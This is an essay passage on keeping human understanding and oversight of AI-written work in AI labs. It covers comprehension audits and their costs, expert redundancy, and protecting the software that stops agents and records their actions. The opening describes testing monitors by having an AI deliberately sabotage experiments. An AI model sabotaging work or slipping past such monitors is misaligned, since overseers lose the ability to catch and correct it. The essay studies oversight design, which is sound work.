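Companies can test automated oversight by telling an AI to sabotage experiments and seeing whether the monitoring systems catch it. Good results would justify relying more on those systems, at least for the kinds of sabotage tested. Bodkin and colleagues would require human oversight until a developer has a strong case that its system is safe without it. A supporter of automation could fairly ask for the same evidence about human oversight. No AI laboratory has yet tried comprehension audits, so nobody knows whether they would prevent any failures.

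The other objection is that deep understanding takes too much effort to keep everywhere. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) warns that making workers preserve manual routines can waste time. It argues for a "usable chain of understanding", in which someone, but not necessarily everyone, can explain and challenge a decision. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) likewise says that people don't need to fully understand every discovery, and that institutions may eventually divide responsibility between people and AI differently.

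Sharing the knowledge reduces the burden, but a group with only one expert in each part can easily lose knowledge it needs. Suppose a company has 20 critical components, each with a single expert who has an independent 10% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that at least one component loses its expert is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With two experts for each component, the chance that at least one component loses both is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) therefore includes passing abilities on to new members in its definition of a community's understanding.

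Auditing a sample of contributions is feasible. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' introduction to the company. At that rate of about 52 hours per audit, auditing all of 1,000 contributions in a quarter would take 52,000 hours, the work of about 100 people. Audits take less time than researchers spend understanding work they could simply have approved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review already limits the pace of work at Anthropic. If review takes a fifth of the time a project needs, even instant coding can make the project at most five times faster.

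Pausing work after a failed audit may waste less computing capacity than it seems. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the processors allocated to that class of model fell by 59% within a week, but other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. The company still lost time on Astra, which matters if a competitor does not pause.

*When Not to Automate* (2026) gives a reason for caution in choosing which human roles to give up: in its four examples, the organisation can reverse a decision to keep people, but not the failure that might follow from removing them. The same reasoning can guide where an AI company keeps deep understanding. If the company can pause a faulty component and return to an older version, experts can study the fault afterwards. It can't rely on this when the fault is in the software that stops agents, saves checkpoints or records what agents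 have done, because people need that software to stop and reverse other failures. If designers keep these parts small and separate, a few people can know them thoroughly, however much code the agents write elsewhere.
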